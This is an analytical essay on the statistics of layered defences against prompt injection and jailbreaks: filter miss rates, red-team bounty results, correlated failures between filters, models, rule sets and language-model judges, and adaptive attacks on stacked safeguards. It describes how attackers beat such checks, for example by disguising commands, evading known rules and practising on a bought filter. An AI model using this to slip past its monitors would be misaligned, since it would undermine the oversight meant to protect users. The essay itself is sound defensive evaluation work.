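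This defence is a set of instructions to the model. The study's input filter, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, had a severe leak at round 39, earlier than any other defence in the extended test. The order in which the defences failed may be partly due to luck, since each of those that failed seems to have had only one long run. Deep and colleagues warn against relying on tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but two of their own defences failed at rounds 247 and 277, which even a 100-round test would have missed.

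Only the configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in a reported 15,000 attacks. This filter blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. The scoring program also searched for exact text, so Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both could have missed a reworded or encoded secret.

### Red-team hours and bounties

Some developers report how much work it took to break a classifier. They hire people to attack the system (red-teaming) or offer a bounty for each weakness found. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of the classifiers Anthropic uses against jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An injection filter does a different job, but a supplier could test it in the same way.

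Participants looked for a single strategy that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the model answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

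One success in 198,000 attempts, or 0.0005%, measures how often this group, working for these prizes, discovered a new way in. It is not the classifier's miss rate, because the attempts include all the failed experiments of people still looking for a way in. The one success was a strategy that its discoverer could reuse, and the chance that the classifier stops an attacker who already has it may be close to zero.

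The 1,736 hours are the combined effort of everyone, including those who found nothing, whereas the successful attack took 30 hours. If skilled work costs $200 an hour, that attack cost about $6,000, which a buyer can compare with what a thief would gain. Littlewood and Strigini had proposed a similar measure for security in general, the time until the first successful intrusion, but the measure here uses hours of effort instead of calendar time.

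Such results depend heavily on who takes part. In the bounty for an earlier version of the classifiers, participants submitted 569,000 queries without finding a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found such strategies, using automated tools and considerable effort. Comparisons between versions are also uncertain. The oldest version in the paper had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the production version had one in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the production version's result is only modest evidence of improvement.

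The Opus 5 system card reports tests of classifiers that guard against prompt injection by inspecting what a tool returns before the model acts on it, much as the invented filter inspects email. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The classifiers reduced the number of scenarios it broke from 13 to 4 with Opus 5, and from 23 to 15 with the older Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic had trained the attacker against earlier models, so it had not adapted to Opus 5. A bounty for people attacking Opus 5 directly was still being set up when the card was published.

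The card also reports that professional red-teamers were given ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. They broke 11 with the safeguards off and none with the company's strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those that users will meet, zero failures in 129 would still be compatible with up to about 2.3% of scenarios being breakable in ten attempts.

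### Whether a percentage means anything

Many security practitioners would reject the percentages altogether. In their field, as Nasr and colleagues explain, a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers cannot reliably get past it. Cryptographers go further and define security against every possible attacker within a stated limit on computing power. If a filter stops 99 of 100 attacks, an attacker who knows the one that works has no reason to send the others, so the share stopped is irrelevant. Testing cannot establish that a filter is secure either, because it can show only that determined attempts to break the filter failed.

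Littlewood and Strigini argue that the owner of a system is no less uncertain about when an attack will succeed just because the attack is deliberate. Their argument draws on an older dispute about software. Nobody knows when a program will receive an input that makes it fail, so its failures are uncertain even though the same input makes it fail every time. Some engineers called these failures "systematic" and thought that probability did not apply to them. Since many attacks happen only once, Littlewood and Strigini treat the probability of a successful one as a degree of belief, which doesn't require a long series of trials. They also ask what people who reject probability mean when they call a system "sufficiently" secure.

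This seems right about probability, but it does not justify the supplier's 5%. An owner can hold a reasonable degree of belief that the filter will fail next month, but the benchmark may contribute very little to that belief. The practitioners' standard also has a problem, because it gives every breakable filter the same grade. Nasr and colleagues themselves apply it less strictly. They report how many attempts each detector withstood and recommend detectors as a limited defence that blocks unsophisticated attacks.

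Percentages can also support comparisons when they cannot support forecasts. In one test in the Opus 5 system card, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Schneier (2026) draws this comparative conclusion in his title, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Littlewood and Strigini regard such comparisons as a main strength of probabilistic methods, because one design can be better than another under a wide range of assumptions. For detectors, that range may be narrow, because Liu's rankings changed considerably from one benchmark to the next.

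### Mass attacks and single opponents

The usefulness of a measured rate depends a good deal on the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini contrast vandalism by large crowds, which produces plenty of data and is often predictable, with a one-off attack by a hostile government, for which they think statistical extrapolation is close to impossible.

Most injections sent to the invented company might come from mass campaigns, whose senders reuse the same text on thousands of targets and never learn which filter stopped them. The company could estimate this month's miss rate by checking a random sample of delivered emails by hand and combining the result with the filter's log of blocked attacks. The estimate would be valid for the attacks the company actually receives, and probably a fair guide to next month's rate.

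An attack success rate measured across a crowd can look stable even when the attackers are trying hard. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models from 0.5% to 8.5%. However, every model was successfully attacked at least once, and attackers can copy a method that works. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the discovery of a vulnerability from the surge in attacks that exploit it afterwards. If a fifth of next month's attacks used a newly published trick that the hypothetical filter always misses, its miss rate would rise from 5% to 24% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%).

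A single determined opponent may have to practise on the live system, where every failure raises an alarm, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If the company reliably shut the sender out after three blocked emails, the opponent would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting one through first, even at the benchmark's miss rate. But somebody would have to notice the three alarms, which is doubtful in an office that already gets 100 false ones a day.

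An opponent who can buy the same filter can practise on it in private without raising alarms. Practising on a different system may not be enough. Ninety-five attacks identified by He and Zharmagambetov worked against the Qwen model but failed against every closed model in the competition.

Suppose the company's assessor puts the chance that such an opponent already has an email that passes the filter at 30%, and otherwise trusts the benchmark. The chance that the filter misses the opponent's next email is then

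0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335.

Improving the benchmark miss rate from 5% to 1% would lower this only to 30.7%, because almost all of it comes from the assessor's 30% estimate. That estimate has to be based on the attacker's resources, whether the filter is for sale, and how long skilled people have taken to break it.

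## When can the miss rates of separate layers be multiplied?

For the invented email assistant, multiplying the miss rates of the filter, the model and the action gate gave an attack success rate of 1 in 4,000. That figure assumes that the layers fail independently. If the attacks that beat one layer are more likely than others to beat the next, the true success rate is higher, sometimes much higher.

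### The covariance of two layers

This calculation covers only the filter and the model. For an attack x, let f(x) be the chance that the filter misses it and m(x) the chance that the model obeys it. Let P(x) be the chance that the next attack is x. The filter's miss rate F is the average of f(x) over all attacks, weighted by P(x), and the model's miss rate M is the average of m(x) with the same weights. Littlewood and Strigini use this set-up for two intrusion detectors that monitor one network.

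Assume that, for any given attack, the filter's success or failure does not affect the model's. The chance that x beats both layers is then f(x) × m(x), and the chance that the next attack beats both is the weighted average

Σ P(x) f(x) m(x).

To compare this with F × M, write f(x) as F plus the deviation f(x) − F, and m(x) as M plus the deviation m(x) − M. Multiplying these out gives four terms, and two of them vanish because deviations from an average always average to zero. What remains is

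P(both fail) = F × M + cov(f, m).

Simple multiplication gives F × M. The covariance, cov(f, m), is the average of (f(x) − F) × (m(x) − M). It is positive if attacks that are unusually hard for the filter tend to be hard for the model too, and negative if they tend to be easy for the model. We can multiply the two miss rates only when the covariance is zero. That happens, for example, when one layer does equally well against every attack, because its miss rate then never differs from its average.

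Shared conditions can undermine the assumption that the layers miss a given attack independently. An overloaded server, for instance, might weaken both layers. Littlewood and Strigini handle this by including the conditions in the attack's description, so the same email counts as one attack under heavy load and another under light load.

### Plain and disguised attacks

Nobody can know f(x) and m(x) for every possible attack, but an assessor may be able to estimate miss rates for broad classes. Suppose again that 90% of attacks are plain commands and 10% are disguised as routine office requests, this time with a sharper difference between them:

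| Class | Share of attacks | Filter misses | Model obeys | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Disguised | 10% | 41% | 55% | 22.55% |
| All attacks | 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

The average miss rates are still 5% and 10%, and multiplying them gives 0.5%, but 2.3% of attacks get past both layers. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is the covariance.

We get the same answer by following the emails through the system. Disguised attacks make up 10% of the attacks that arrive but 82% of those that pass the filter (0.041/0.05). As a result, the model obeys 46% of the injections it reads, and the combined miss rate is 5% × 46% = 2.3%. Multiplication always works if each layer's rate is measured on the attacks that got past the earlier layers. The supplier would be wrong to use the model's rate on attacks in general.

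If the gate misses 5% of harmful actions from either class, then 46 of 40,000 attacks succeed, or about 1 in 870. Without the filter, 200 would succeed, as before. The filter therefore reduces successful attacks by a factor of about 4.3, not the advertised twenty, even though all the miss rates used to calculate the advertised figure are correct.

An attacker who sends only disguised emails gets about 22.6% of them past both the filter and the model. The gate then lets 451 of 40,000 attacks succeed, compared with 1,100 if the company removed the filter. Against this attacker, the filter reduces successful attacks by a factor of only 2.4.

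Improving one layer may barely reduce the rate at which attacks beat both. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, raises the possibility that work on individual components has almost no effect on the failures they share. Suppose the developer trains the model to obey only 0.5% of plain attacks instead of 5%. Its overall miss rate falls from 10% to about 6%, which would look impressive in an evaluation of the model alone. But the joint miss rate falls only from 2.30% to 2.26%, because nearly all the attacks that beat both layers are disguised.

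The 2.3% is still correct only if the layers' miss rates have no covariance within each class. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this condition holds if at least one layer performs equally well against all the attacks in a class. Suppose instead that half the disguised emails are subtle, with miss rates of 72% for the filter and 90% for the model, and half are crude, with miss rates of 10% and 20%. The class averages remain 41% and 55%, but the overall joint miss rate rises to 3.4%. An attacker who sends only subtle emails gets past both layers 65% of the time.

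### Why separate development is not enough

Buying layers from suppliers who have never met does not avoid the covariance. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered programs that separate programmers write to the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

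If we choose two programmers at random and they work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Let p be the average of θ(x), which is the average failure probability of one program. Averaging the square over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ.

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (ignoring inputs that never occur). Any variation in difficulty therefore makes separately written programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even though the programmers' choices are independent.

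Littlewood gives the example of flight-control software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in good weather. He also describes a similar model by Hughes for physical equipment, such as two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the same way, a miss by the filter is evidence that the email was disguised.

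Suppose the company buys a second filter from a supplier who uses the same methods as the first. It also misses 1% of plain attacks and 41% of disguised ones. Together the two filters miss 1.69% of attacks, nearly seven times the 0.25% they would miss if their misses were independent. The second filter still cuts the misses to about a third. A second copy of the first filter would catch no additional attacks if the filter is deterministic, because both copies would miss the same emails.

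Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair can do better or worse, so the formula can't replace an assessment of the two products the company has bought.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming runs several separately written programs on the same input and uses the majority output. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cost long confined the method mostly to safety-critical work, but that language models have made extra versions cheap and people are experimenting with it again. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the main test of the method's central assumption, that separately written programs fail independently.

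Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

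Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. Six programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on less than 1% of cases. If the programs failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

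Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

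The experiment drew sustained criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them as a class project, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also argued that Knight and Leveson had not followed the strict development process that the method requires, and that this process would have removed most of the faults.

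In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Even programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. The specification for the critics' later experiment was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left less room for the programs to differ.

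A NASA-led team that included one of the critics then collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, also rejected independence. The criticism about scale still matters, because small student programs are a poor guide to the strength of the dependence in a large commercial system. But it is no reason to assume that the dependence would be zero, and the critics had no measurements showing that it was.

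Having several versions reduced the average failure rate from 700 per million cases for a single program to about 40 across the possible groups of three. Multiplying the programs' individual rates would have predicted only about 1 per million. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

The Centre for Software Reliability's *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance* notes that Airbus flight computers and railway signalling systems used diverse software for many years without reports of safety-relevant failures due to software design faults. That record took years to accumulate, but a regulator has to decide before the system goes into service. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that the assessor must estimate the actual dependence in each system, and that this is hard.

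### Getting below independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all programmers come from one population, so they all find the same inputs difficult. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance is replaced by the covariance of the two functions, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

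To see the effect, replace the assistant's model with one that obeys 11% of plain attacks but only 1% of disguised ones. Its average is still 10%, and the filter is unchanged. The joint rate is now

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0014, or 0.14%.

This is less than a third of the 0.5% that independence would give. Even if an attacker chooses the best class, only 0.41% of disguised attacks beat both layers, compared with 22.6% with the original model.

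Littlewood and Strigini mention experiments in which different procedures for finding software faults did better together than independence would predict. But different methods can also have similar weaknesses. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* identifies Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case, provided that difficulty varies by the same amount under both methods.

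### Three ways to make layers differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to diversity, according to how much the designer knows about the causes of failure.

Separation means isolating the layers from shared causes of failure. The company could run the filter and the model on different machines, and their developers could avoid sharing training data. Separation alone can at best make the layers fail independently, and it will normally fall short of that because the layers still receive the same emails. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, regard separate development as the most important step, because human errors are partly random and nobody can predict most of their effects.

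Under forced diversity, the designer makes the layers work in different ways without knowing exactly which attacks each will miss. For example, the company could pair a filter that classifies the text of an email with a detector that reads the model's internal activity, like the one Fomin tested. The benefit is hard to predict because many steps lie between a design decision and a failure in use. In their 2000 report, Littlewood and Strigini expect differences in the basic approach to help more than differences in the code. Two text classifiers written in different programming languages but trained on the same attacks would probably miss much the same attacks in use.

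Tailored diversity uses knowledge of each layer's weaknesses. In defence in depth, each layer should be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. The filter and the original model are both weak against disguised requests, so the company could make its gate especially strict about the actions such requests usually seek, such as forwarding files. The table compares three gates that would all miss 5% of harmful actions if the model obeyed every attack:

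| Gate | Misses after plain attacks | Misses after disguised attacks | Successes in 40,000 mixed attacks | Successes in 40,000 disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to disguised attacks | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 45 |
| Equally good against both | 5% | 5% | 46 | 451 |
| Weak where the other layers are weak | 3% | 23% | 208 | 2,075 |

Multiplying the miss rates predicts that ten of the mixed attacks will succeed. With the tailored gate, fewer than ten do. With the gate that shares the other layers' weakness, more than 200 succeed, although multiplication predicts only 200 for a system without any filter. A buyer who saw only the average miss rates could not tell these gates apart.

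The best product to add to an existing layer may therefore be one with a higher average miss rate. Suppose the company considers a second filter that misses 13% of plain attacks and 3% of disguised ones, or 12% overall. Together with the original filter, it would miss 0.24% of attacks, whereas the original filter and the second supplier's filter, which misses 5% on average, together miss 1.69%. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini warn against simply choosing the two highest-ranked intrusion detectors.

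They are more hopeful about tailoring for detectors than for ordinary software. A designer can often see which cues a detector uses, and so which attacks it is likely to miss, whereas programmers rarely know in advance which faults their code will contain. A list of the attacks each product "covers" is still not enough, because a detector may catch only some of the attacks in a class it nominally covers.

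### Limits that need no independence

An assessor who knows nothing about the covariance can still put a limit on the joint rate. An attack that beats both layers must beat each of them, so the joint rate can't exceed the smaller miss rate. With a filter that misses 5% of injections and a model that obeys 10%, the joint rate is between 0% and 5%. At 5%, the model would obey every injection that passed the filter, but the filter would still halve the number the model obeyed.

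Under this limit, the filter may earn no credit in the full stack. Suppose the assessor accepts that the model and the gate together let 1 attack in 200 (0.5%) succeed. That is below the filter's miss rate of 5%, so the limit is 1 in 200 with or without the filter. A layer earns credit under this rule only if it misses fewer attacks than the rest of the stack combined.

Littlewood and Strigini obtain a tighter limit by taking the smaller miss rate in each class and averaging the results. With the original model this makes no difference, because the filter has the smaller rate in both classes and the average is still 5%. With the model that obeys 11% of plain attacks and 1% of disguised ones, the smaller rate is 1% in each class, so the joint rate can't exceed 1% even if failures within a class are completely dependent. Attackers can't raise this limit by sending more of one kind of attack,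 because it is the same for both classes. The limit depends on the class rates being right and on every attack belonging to one of the classes.

Testing the whole stack also avoids the assumption of independence. By the rule for tests without failures, 12,000 independent attacks without a success would support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 4,000 at 95% confidence, provided they matched the attack profile. Not every system can be tested this way. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires. The email assistant's target is modest enough to test directly, though measuring real layers together has its own problems.

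### How false alarms accumulate

Adding a filter that can block emails can only reduce the number of attacks that get through, if the other layers stay the same. But it also blocks some harmless emails, and Littlewood and Strigini count these false alarms among the costs of each extra detector. If either of two filters can block an email, and their false-alarm rates are A and B, the combined false-alarm rate is

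A + B − the share of harmless emails that both flag.

If two filters each have a 1% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1.99%, so an office that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day loses 199 of them instead of the 100 it would lose with one filter. With five such filters it loses 490. Dependence that makes false alarms overlap lowers the combined rate, which for two filters ranges from 2% if they never flag the same harmless email to 1% if they flag exactly the same ones. Filters that use different cues may therefore catch more attacks together but also lose more legitimate mail.

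If the office can tolerate only 100 lost emails a day, it must raise the thresholds, perhaps until each filter has a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Each filter then misses more attacks, so the joint miss rate calculated at the old thresholds no longer applies. A fair comparison between one filter and two must hold the combined false-alarm rate fixed.

The company could instead require two of three filters to agree before blocking an email. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the office would lose only about three harmless emails a day. But an attack would then need to fool only two filters. With three separately built filters that each miss 1% of plain attacks and 41% of disguised ones, voting misses 3.7% of attacks, compared with 5% for a single filter and 0.7% when any one of the three can block an email. Voting therefore gives up most of the protection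 the extra filters could provide.

An action gate adds its own interruptions, and a task may have to pass it many times. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and these errors are independent, a task that needs ten actions has nearly a 10% chance of being interrupted at least once.

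## How dependent are the failures of real security layers?

The hypothetical filter reduces successful attacks by a factor of 20 if its failures are independent of the model's, but only by a factor of 4.3 if both are weak against disguised requests. To find out which figure is closer for real products, researchers must run several layers on the same attacks and count how often they fail together. Security specialists commonly recommend combining different detectors, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues say in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that evidence this works is rare.

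### Antivirus engines and intrusion detectors

Antivirus software suits this kind of study because many companies sell engines that do the same job, and researchers can send one file to all of them. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) studied self-propagating malware in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) report in *Diversity for Security* that the analysis used 1,599 samples, which decoy computers had collected over 178 days, and that VirusTotal, an online scanning service, ran 32 engines on them. The results suggested significant gains from using more than one engine.

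Thirty-two engines make 496 pairs. Almost any pairing will improve detection somewhat, so an improvement does not show that the engines fail independently. A buyer who picks the best of the 496 pairs should expect that pair to perform less well on new malware, because its lead will be partly luck. The engines scanned samples that already existed, so attackers could not adapt to a particular pair.

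The dependence between two products can change while they are in use. Snort and Suricata are open-source intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for signs of attack. Gashi and Ul Asad (2018), in *Diversity in Open Source Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the two products' rules and lists of blocked addresses from May to October 2017, and Asad and Gashi (2021) extended the comparison to the products' alerts. They expect the rules and lists to account for most of the difference between the products, and maintainers regularly add, change and delete entries. A joint miss rate therefore applies only to the versions tested. If both maintainers later add a rule for the same newly published attack, the products become more alike.

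### Rules and model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) counts joint failures among five layers that resemble the assistant's action gate. One layer is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of a proposed action. The other four are language-model judges: three Claude models from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Each layer returns allow, warn, block or review, and "review" sends the action to a person.

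The test contained 1,119 actions, including 560 that a layer ought to block. For now, a layer misses one of these dangerous actions if it answers "allow" or "warn". The table shows two of the pairs:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses predicted by multiplication | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

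Haiku missed 29 of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, or about half, although it missed only 10.5% of dangerous actions overall. The rules missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, close to their usual rate.

Judges from different companies also shared failures. Yang ran a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its failures overlapped with those of the Claude models and GPT-5.5 about as much as the Claude models' failures did with one another. A buyer who wants layers that fail on different actions would apparently do better to change the type of layer than the supplier.

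### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare pairs that have different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". Let P be the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The number of layers is

n = ln P / ln g,

so g raised to the power n gives P. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, which makes n about 1.32. One judge would miss 10.5% of dangerous actions and two independent judges would miss 1.1%, so this pair is worth about one and a third judges. The rules and Opus come to 2.06 layers, slightly more than two because they failed together slightly less often than multiplication predicts.

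Under complete dependence, the worse layer misses everything the better layer misses, so P equals the better layer's miss rate, and the score n is 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Yang also tested a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. The list and a judge would together score at least 1.83 even under complete dependence, so their actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are almost uninformative.

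Across all the main pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

### Seven joint misses

The rules and Opus failed together in seven of 560 cases, too few to establish that they fail independently. The 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the rate expected if they failed independently.

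Before collecting the final judgments from the Claude models, Yang set a standard for calling two layers independent. It uses the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. The ratio is 1 if the layers are independent, and Yang required its 90% interval to lie entirely between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met this standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

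All four pairs met a looser standard, a correlation below 0.30, but so did a pair of judges whose failures were clearly related. Yang therefore discarded that standard and claims only to have detected no dependence between the rules and the judges.

The choice of test actions may also favour the rules. Yang created AgentTrust, the software that contains the rules, and all three sources of actions come from that project. The developers had tuned the rules on the project's own benchmark and added more when a later collection exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions from each of these two sources. But they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) in a held-out collection about cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, which the default rules do not target. A layer with that miss rate would only about halve the number of dangerous actions that get through, even if its failures were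 independent of its partner's.

Data from another research team gave a less favourable result. Each layer missed more than half of the 558 risky commands tested. In the pairs that combined rules with a judge, the two layers' failures were about midway between independent and completely dependent.

None of these results involve an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Yang warns operators not to treat a score near two as protection against an attack aimed at what both layers miss.

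### Referrals to a person

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions (1.4%) and was the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 55 (9.8%), about as many as some of the other judges. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, and counting "review" as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 each time.

How many of the 47 referrals would stop a dangerous action depends on the person who receives them. If that person refused dangerous actions only 13.6% of the time, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 6 of the referrals would stop one. GPT-5.5 and the person together would then miss 8.7% of dangerous actions.

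If referrals count as misses, all three Claude judges missed the same 32 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 would have stopped 13 of them and the rules 28, even though the rules had a higher miss rate overall (13.9%, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5).

Improving one layer may not make the stack safer. An extra set of cloud rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But any three of the four judges would already have stopped every action that the new rules caught, so a stack of three judges and the rules was no safer.

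### The model that answered

Yang also recorded which model answered each request. The requests for Claude Opus 5 went out in 112 batches, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, this record was the only sign of the change. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection and 32% of those in the project's own benchmark, so any comparison between the two collections was partly a comparison between two models.

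The plan was to base the main analysis on the more common version, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept every batch and also reported each version separately. The correlation with the rules was close to zero for both versions.

A change of model version can affect a layer's own miss rate much more. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions. In a separate run, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21, though it raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The contrast between the two types of pair remained. An operator whose supplier changes the model without notice could still be using a miss rate measured on the old one.

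### Three ways to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied jailbreaks, and their main experiments put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small, publicly available model. One is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies. The others include a filter for unlikely-looking text, two detectors that read Vicuna's internal activity, and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

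Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people use "failing together" for three different quantities. Suppose an attacker wants the invented assistant to forward a payroll file. One email might get past the filter and a different one past the gate. Both layers have then failed against attacks with the same goal, but neither email necessarily gets past both.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What the researcher counts |
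|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Attacks each layer separately, with prompts adapted to it | Goals that the attacker can reach past both layers |
| Joint failure on one input | Sends the same prompt to both layers | Prompts that beat both layers |
| Success against the assembled stack | Adapts to all the layers working together | Goals that the attacker can reach past the stack |

The covariance formula describes joint failure on one input. An operator cares about how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack. That can't be calculated from the other two quantities, because the layers may affect each other and the attacker can adapt to the combination.

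### Shared vulnerable behaviours

For each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of 100 harmful requests an adaptive attack could get Vicuna to answer. They then calculated the correlation between the records for each pair of safeguards, where 1 means the attack succeeded on exactly the same requests. The correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

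But they had also run the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, changing only the random choices in the search. The three pairwise correlations between those runs averaged 0.620 and differed from each other by up to 0.094. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above that average. The experiment therefore detected no more agreement between two safeguards than between two attacks on the unprotected model.

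Much of the agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%. With a second statistical method, the share due to difficulty was 83%. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the share was only 34% with the first method. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges also ranged from 32% to 62%, so an assessor can't apply the share from one study to another stack.

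The cause of a joint failure matters more to a designer than to the operator, for whom the harm is the same whatever the cause. If the dependence comes from the requests, replacing one safeguard with another may not remove it.

### The same prompt and the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts to measure whether safeguards fail together on the same input. The results for two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so every result was Vicuna's own reply. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that the two mechanisms share a deep flaw. Comparing their results with those of the unprotected model shows that the safeguards had no effect, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including that model in every such test.

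They then attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model as one stack. From the separate attacks, they could count the requests that had succeeded against all six, which came to 47.3%. The attack on the assembled stack succeeded on 57.3%. The strongest of the six had let through 64.7% by itself, so the stack delivered less than half of the improvement that the separate results suggested. (Simply multiplying the six success rates would give about 14%, but each rate already includes Vicuna's own refusals, so the multiplication counts those six times.)

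Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions among the safeguards. Chance probably explains some of it, because requiring an attack to succeed in several separate runs lowers the count even when there are no safeguards to interact. Against the unprotected model, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. If two runs had a correlation of 0.620, both would succeed on only about 67%.

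The evidence that safeguards interact is clearer for harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all seven safeguards separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused with at least one of them. With all seven combined, 83 were refused, including 23 that had not been refused with any single safeguard. Some safeguards change the prompt that Vicuna receives, which can alter the results of the others.

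### A guard model under two attacks

The guard model seemed by far the best of the seven safeguards against an automated search, which succeeded on 74% of requests against unprotected Vicuna and 3% with the guard in place. The guard made little difference against a second family of attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, in which a language model writes and revises the prompts. With about a thirtieth of the search's budget, these attacks succeeded on 22% of requests against unprotected Vicuna and 19% with the guard.

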